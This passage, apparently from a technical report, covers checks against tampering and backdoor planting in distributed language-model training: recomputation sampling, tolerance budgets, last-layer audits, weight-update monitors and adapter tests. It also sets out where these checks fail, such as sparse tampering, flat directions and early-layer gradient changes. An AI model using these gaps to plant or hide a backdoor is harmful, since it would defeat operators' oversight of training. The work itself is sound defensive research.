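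Even when every hop is protected, C has to trust B's addition. If B sends 1.3, C can't tell whether that total includes A's honest 0.6. The sites could avoid this by signing their own gradients and sending them separately. With n sites, this takes n/2 times as much traffic as a ring all-reduce, which is four times as much for eight sites and the same amount for two. Separate gradients also let a defender compare the sites.

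Authentication doesn't stop an intruder who controls a machine and its keys, but special hardware can make such control harder to gain. A trusted execution environment is an isolated part of a processor that even the machine's operating system can't access, and it can prove to a remote party which program it is running. Ge, Qu and colleagues (2026) report in *Towards TEE-Certified DP* that among NVIDIA's GPUs, only the newest, such as the Blackwell B200, fully support trusted execution. Slow encrypted transfers limit the previous generation, and older GPUs have no support. Training language models entirely inside the protected part of an ordinary processor was 8.0 to 9.2 times slower than training on GPUs.

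### Repeating a step elsewhere

If an operator can't trust a site's machines, it can repeat some of their work on machines it does trust. It has to do this a few steps at a time because, as *SciCheck* (2026) points out, two complete runs from different random starting points produce different but equally valid models, so there is no single correct final model to compare against. Over a few steps from the same weights and batches, the results should match apart from rounding.

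The site must publish a hash (a short fingerprint) of its weights, optimizer state and list of batches before anyone there knows which steps the operator will check. If the site later hands over different records, they won't match the hash.

Ma and colleagues propose a spare copy of the model that could make such checks continuously. At each step, this "shadow" replica recomputes the gradient of one regular copy, and the software compares the two as it adds up the results. In a run with 64 regular copies, the shadow would need about 1.6% more hardware and check each copy once every 64 steps on average. The researchers suggest this for faulty chips and did not test it. To catch an intruder, the operator would also have to run the shadow on separately secured machines and keep secret which copy it is checking until that copy has submitted its gradient.

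The check has to use the same message the other sites received, or a compromised site could send the checker a correct gradient and everyone else a false one. The operator should also repeat the addition of the sites' gradients, which takes far less computation than computing them.

A matching result shows that the gradient follows from the reported weights and data, but not that either is harmless. The two gradients will agree even if the reported batch itself contains poisoned text, or if earlier tampering changed the weights and the current step is untampered.

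### How many steps to recheck

Checking a random sample of steps costs much less than checking all of them. Suppose the operator checks each step with an independent probability p, and someone tampers with M steps. The chance of checking at least one tampered step is

1 − (1 − p)^M

With p = 1% and M = 300, the chance of missing all 300 tampered steps is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%, so the operator has about a 95% chance of checking at least one. In a run of 450,000 steps, the operator repeats about 4,500 steps to find tampering that affects only 0.07% of the run.

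| Tampered steps | Checking 0.1% of steps | Checking 1% | Checking 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
| 10 | 1% | 10% | 65% |
| 50 | 5% | 39% | 99.5% |
| 300 | 26% | 95% | over 99.9% |
| 3,000 | 95% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Spreading a change over more steps makes each step look more ordinary, but it also gives the operator more chances to check an altered one. If the operator checks 1% of steps, going from 10 tampered steps to 100 raises the chance of detection from 10% to 63%.

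Here p is the chance that the operator reruns the altered computation. If the operator reruns the work of one machine in a thousand at every step, p is only 0.1% for tampering on a single machine.

Sampling is weakest against a small number of damaging steps. If an operator checks 1% of steps, ten tampered steps have a 90% chance of all escaping. Ge and colleagues studied how much such sparse cheating could achieve in a different setting, where a company promises to add noise to its gradients to protect the people in its training data but secretly submits some false gradients to get a more accurate model. With 50 false gradients, the best of three strategies improved the model by less than one point on every task except one, where the gain was 2.3 points. An operator would have to check 5.8% of steps to have a 95% chance of catching at least one of 50 tampered steps.

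However, better overall accuracy is a broad goal, and the same researchers' worst-case theorem suggests that a few steps can do far more toward a narrow one. If every false gradient exposed the same person's data, the privacy loss could grow by a factor of hundreds. A backdoor is also a narrow goal, so the accuracy results don't show that 50 steps are too few to plant one. The researchers' system limits the harm from each step by checking the length of every submitted gradient, which takes little computation. An operator could run the same check on every site's update.

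Sampling also works less well when sites exchange updates rarely. If an attacker tampered with ten of the 200 exchanges in the DiLoCo experiment, a 95% chance of catching at least one would require checking about 26% of all exchanges. Each exchange covers 100 local steps, so this would mean repeating about a quarter of the training.

### Saving enough to repeat a step

Saving the exact weights before every step of a large run is impractical. *OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) addresses this for companies that pay an outside provider to fine-tune a model. The provider saves its state only at the end of each block of steps and commits to all of these states. A random draw then picks the blocks that a committee will replay. Using blocks of 2,000 steps instead of one cut storage and transfers for a 4-billion-parameter model by a factor of 1,996. The audit added 14.3% to the computation.

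With long blocks, the operator samples whole blocks instead of single steps, which changes the odds of catching tampering. A run of 450,000 steps has 225 blocks of 2,000. If all 300 tampered steps fall in one block, replaying three random blocks has only a 1.3% chance of finding them, even though it takes more computation than checking 1% of individual steps. In data-parallel training, a trusted site can avoid this problem because it holds the same weights as the other sites and can save its own copy before each secretly chosen step.

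One failed check doesn't show when the tampering began. If the tampering continued without a break, the operator can find the start by repeatedly testing the middle of the remaining range. With one checkpoint for every 5,000 steps, as K2-Horizon's developers usually kept, about seven tests would narrow the start to a single 5,000-step stretch of a 450,000-step run. This search doesn't work for intermittent tampering, because an honest step at the midpoint doesn't rule out tampering before it.

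### Rounding and tolerances

Rounding limits how small a change the comparison can detect, because different processors add numbers in different orders and the order can change the rounded result. In single precision, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, because 100,000,001 is rounded to 100,000,000. Reordering the sum as (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1.

An operator that can fix the order of operations on both machines, as Ma and colleagues did, needs no tolerance.

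A checker that uses different hardware has to tolerate some difference in its results. Ge and colleagues compared gradients computed on GPUs with the same gradients recomputed on a CPU. The differences were tiny on most steps, but on rare steps they could be ten times larger than usual. A limit loose enough to avoid stopping honest runs on those steps would also let an attacker make small changes at every step.

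Their system therefore keeps a running total of the differences it tolerates. If a checked gradient differs by less than a first limit, the software adds the difference to the total and stops the run when the total exceeds a set budget. If the difference is larger, the trusted processor repeats the calculation at higher precision. The gradient fails the check if it is still too far off, and otherwise it passes but also uses up part of a budget.

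Suppose honest gradients typically differ by 0.0001, measured in units of the clipping limit. The first limit is 0.01, the budget is 1, and the operator checks 1% of 450,000 steps. Honest differences would add up to about 0.45 over the 4,500 checks, which is within the budget. Changes just under 0.01 at every step would exhaust the budget after 100 checks, or about 10,000 steps. By then, they could have pushed the model by a total of 100 units, 45 times less than the 4,500 units possible over the whole run without the budget. In tests on small language models, the complete system added 4.4% to 14.9% to the training time.

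Su and colleagues set their limits by running honest training on ten types of GPU. To check a block, the committee computes one gradient at the weights from its own replay and another at the weights the provider reported, using the same batch. It compares the differences across the whole range of parameters, from the smallest to the largest, so that averaging doesn't hide a big deviation in a few of them. With these limits, the check wrongly rejected at most 0.43% of honest steps. For the attack tests, the researchers made the limits three times as wide. No attack succeeded, including one by an attacker who knew the limits and stayed within them, while each of three older checks failed in at least one setting.

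These results cover only deviations that show up in the gradient, and flat directions, where the curvature is low, are a likely weak point. A small weight difference d changes the gradient by about Hd, where H is the Hessian. A difference of 0.1 changes the gradient by 10 where the curvature is 100, but by only 0.0001 where it is 0.001. Comparing the weights as well would cover this case better. Su and colleagues prefer comparing gradients because clipping and scaling can shrink a deviation before it reaches the weights, so a defender has reason to compare both.

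### Rechecking only the last layers

*Pots* (Seddik, Souihi and colleagues, 2025) presents a partial form of recomputation called Proof-of-Training-Steps. After each step, the trainer gives an auditor the new weights and a description of the step, including the batch. The auditor starts from the previous weights, keeps the early layers fixed and repeats the update for the last layers only. If the auditor's weights are too far from the trainer's, the step fails the check. The tolerance comes from the distances between repeated honest runs.

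The saving comes from the backward pass, which runs from the model's output toward its input. The auditor can stop after the few layers nearest the output. In the best case, checking a step was three times as fast as training it.

The researchers tested this on four models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters, using a dishonest trainer who put poisoned examples in a batch and reported a clean one. With 10% of the batch poisoned, backdoors that made the models refuse requests worked on 16% to 56% of triggered prompts. At the same rate, the output layer's weights were clearly further off than in honest runs for three of the four models. For the fourth, checking the output layer alone detected the poisoning only when it reached half the batch, but checking a few more layers detected it at lower rates. When the trainer hid three additional poisoned steps from the auditor, the distance more than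 tripled.

A 10% poisoning rate is high. Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor with a far smaller share of poisoned data, and nobody has shown that this check would detect poisoning at that rate.

The check is also worse at catching altered gradients than altered data. Poisoned examples affect the gradients of every layer, including the last. But someone who directly changes an early layer's gradient doesn't affect the last layers' update for that step, so a check of only those layers would miss the change. An auditor can catch some of these changes by repeating the full backward pass on randomly chosen steps. The method also requires identical hardware and became less accurate when the auditor checked several steps at once, and Seddik and colleagues tested it only in fine-tuning.

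### Patterns in the weight updates

Some checks don't require computing the gradient a second time. In their study of numerical faults in attention layers, Huang and colleagues take the difference between the current weights and those from 500 steps earlier. An error that always pushes the weights in the same direction grows larger over those steps than random errors do, so it should show up as a strong pattern in the difference.

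To find it, the researchers break the weight difference into simple patterns, each with a strength (its singular value), and calculate how many patterns effectively share the total squared strength. Four equally strong patterns count as 4. If one of the four has 97% of that total and the others have 1% each, the effective number is 1.2.

At step 15,000 of the run with the worst fault, about 4,000 steps before the loss began to rise, the effective number for the weight differences was 87% of its value in a healthy run. A related measure, the total squared strength divided by the squared strength of the strongest pattern, was down to 51%. The same measures for the weights themselves were still at 97% and 96%, because the accumulated weights hid the recent change. The size of the weight differences was also close to normal, at 104% of the healthy value.

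Milder faults were easier to see in the product of the query and key weights, which is how the model uses them. In one run, the effective number was 17% below the healthy run's for the separate weights and 26% below for the product. The loss started to rise about 1,000 steps after that measurement.

These monitors need only saved weights, so an investigator could apply them to old checkpoints without knowing which site sent which update. Worker momentum, SafeguardSGD and the running averages of Dolatabadi and colleagues require signals from individual workers.

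However, Huang and colleagues built the monitors for faults that eventually damage training, and did not test them on a backdoor. A deliberate change might be spread over many patterns or too small to change the total much. If 100 patterns were equally strong and tampering doubled the squared strength of one, the effective number would fall only from 100 to 99.6. The monitors also need a comparable healthy run, because honest training can concentrate its updates too.

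### Testing what an update does

Behavioral tests look for the planted behavior itself, but they can miss it if run too early. When Biswas and colleagues ran decentralized fine-tuning without their defense, CHORUS, the backdoor's success rate stayed near the attack-free level for twelve rounds before reaching 78% in the worst-affected participant. An operator who tested that participant's model in round 12, even with the correct trigger, could have concluded that it was safe. The loss on ordinary text showed no sign of the attack at any point. Among the attacker's neighbors, it ended at 1.236 without a defense and 1.239 when the participants excluded the attacker.

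CHORUS tests each incoming adapter before the recipient merges it, and the attacker's adapter behaved abnormally from the first round. Without needing to know the trigger, the recipient shows the adapter a few example requests with answers, including a refusal of a request that contains an arbitrary word, and then makes a new request containing the same word. In a run that used this test alone, the attacker's adapter copied the refusal on 43% to 93% of prompts on average, depending on the round, while honest adapters did so on at most about 10%.

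A second test looks for a memorized refusal. The recipients collect phrases that the adapter tends to produce, then measure how much more likely each phrase becomes when the prompt includes it as an example. The example makes a normal model much more likely to repeat the phrase but has little effect on a model that has memorized it. For the planted refusal, the example raised the average probability per token about 2.9-fold in the recipient's own model and slightly lowered it in the attacker's.

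Each test alone missed 8% to 10% of the attacker's updates, and together they missed none. They also wrongly rejected up to 4.7% of honest adapters. When Biswas and colleagues trained an attacker to pass the first test, its scores on that test fell below the alarm limit by round 15, but the second test still caught it.

All of these tests check for refusals, so detecting a backdoor that inserted faulty code, for instance, would require different tests. CHORUS also relies on most of each participant's neighbors being honest, and it made fine-tuning take 3.0 to 4.1 times as long.

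Testing gradients this way would be harder. The operator could apply a site's update to a copy of the model and prompt the copy, but one step of pretraining usually changes behavior too little to measure. The test is better suited to updates that cover many local steps, as in DiLoCo.

### When nobody knows the trigger

Ordinary evaluations can easily miss a rare trigger. If one prompt in a billion contains it, a test with a million random prompts has only a 0.1% chance of including it. Guessing the trigger is also hard, because a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10 billion possible two-token triggers, and a million guesses would cover 0.01% of them.

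More testing may not solve the problem even in principle. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) describe a bank that hires an outside company to train a loan-approval model. The bank can measure the model's accuracy on sample applications, but the company may have built the model so that a tiny change to any application guarantees approval. The researchers prove two results about such backdoors under standard cryptographic assumptions.

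Their first result applies to any classifier. A dishonest trainer can add a backdoor such that nobody without the secret key can feasibly find even one input on which the original and altered models differ. This guarantee only covers testers who submit inputs and see the outputs, so someone who examines the weights might still find the backdoor.

The second result covers testers who also have the weights and the training data, but only for two simple kinds of model (random Fourier features and networks with a single hidden layer). The trainer follows the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers. Nobody has extended this proof to language models trained by gradient descent, and neither result shows that someone could plant such a backdoor by altering gradients in transit.

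*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that backdoors planted only through the labels of poisoned examples can't be this secure. If a training procedure can teach a model to recognize the trigger from examples, a defender with the weights and as many labeled examples as the attacker used can run the same procedure to learn the trigger. Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters agreed with the theory. But an operator who suspects nothing has no examples of the trigger, and the proof doesn't cover backdoors written into the weights another way, such as through a tampered update.

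Goldwasser and colleagues suggest verifying the training instead, so that it no longer matters if a backdoor is undetectable in the finished model. The verifier also has to supply or check the random numbers used in training. Recomputation is a practical version of this idea, so the operator should fix all the random settings before training starts rather than accept those a site reports.

### Comparing the checks

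The costs below come from different systems and tasks, so they show only rough differences.

| Check | What it can catch | What it assumes | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authenticated encryption | Any change on a link | Safe keys and protection at every hop | 16 bytes per message, plus encryption |
| Shadow replica | A wrong gradient from the copy it repeats | A trusted replica and matching arithmetic | One extra copy of the model |
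| Random rechecks of 1% of steps | At least one of 300 altered steps, with 95% probability | Trusted hardware, true records and changes above the tolerance | About 1% more computation, plus saved weights |
| Running total of differences (Ge and colleagues) | Small changes that recur on checked steps | A trusted processor | 4.4–14.9% more time |
| Replayed blocks (Su and colleagues) | Changes that affect the gradient at the end of a block | Honest limits and an honest committee majority | 14.3% more computation |
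| Proof-of-Training-Steps | Undeclared poisoned data and hidden steps | Identical hardware and a visible effect on the last layers | At best, a third of a training step per check |
| Weight-update monitors | Persistent errors concentrated in a few patterns | A comparable healthy run | Saved weights and matrix calculations |
| CHORUS | Refusal backdoors in adapters | An honest majority of neighbors | 3.0–4.1 times the training time |
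| Ordinary evaluation | Behavior that the test prompts bring out | Prompts that contain the trigger | Depends on the number of prompts |

With only two sites, each could repeat a random 1% of the other's steps if it can access the same data. If an intruder controls one site, the other can still freely choose which steps to check and repeat them on uncompromised machines. As with duplicated gradients, resolving a mismatch would require a third computation outside both sites.
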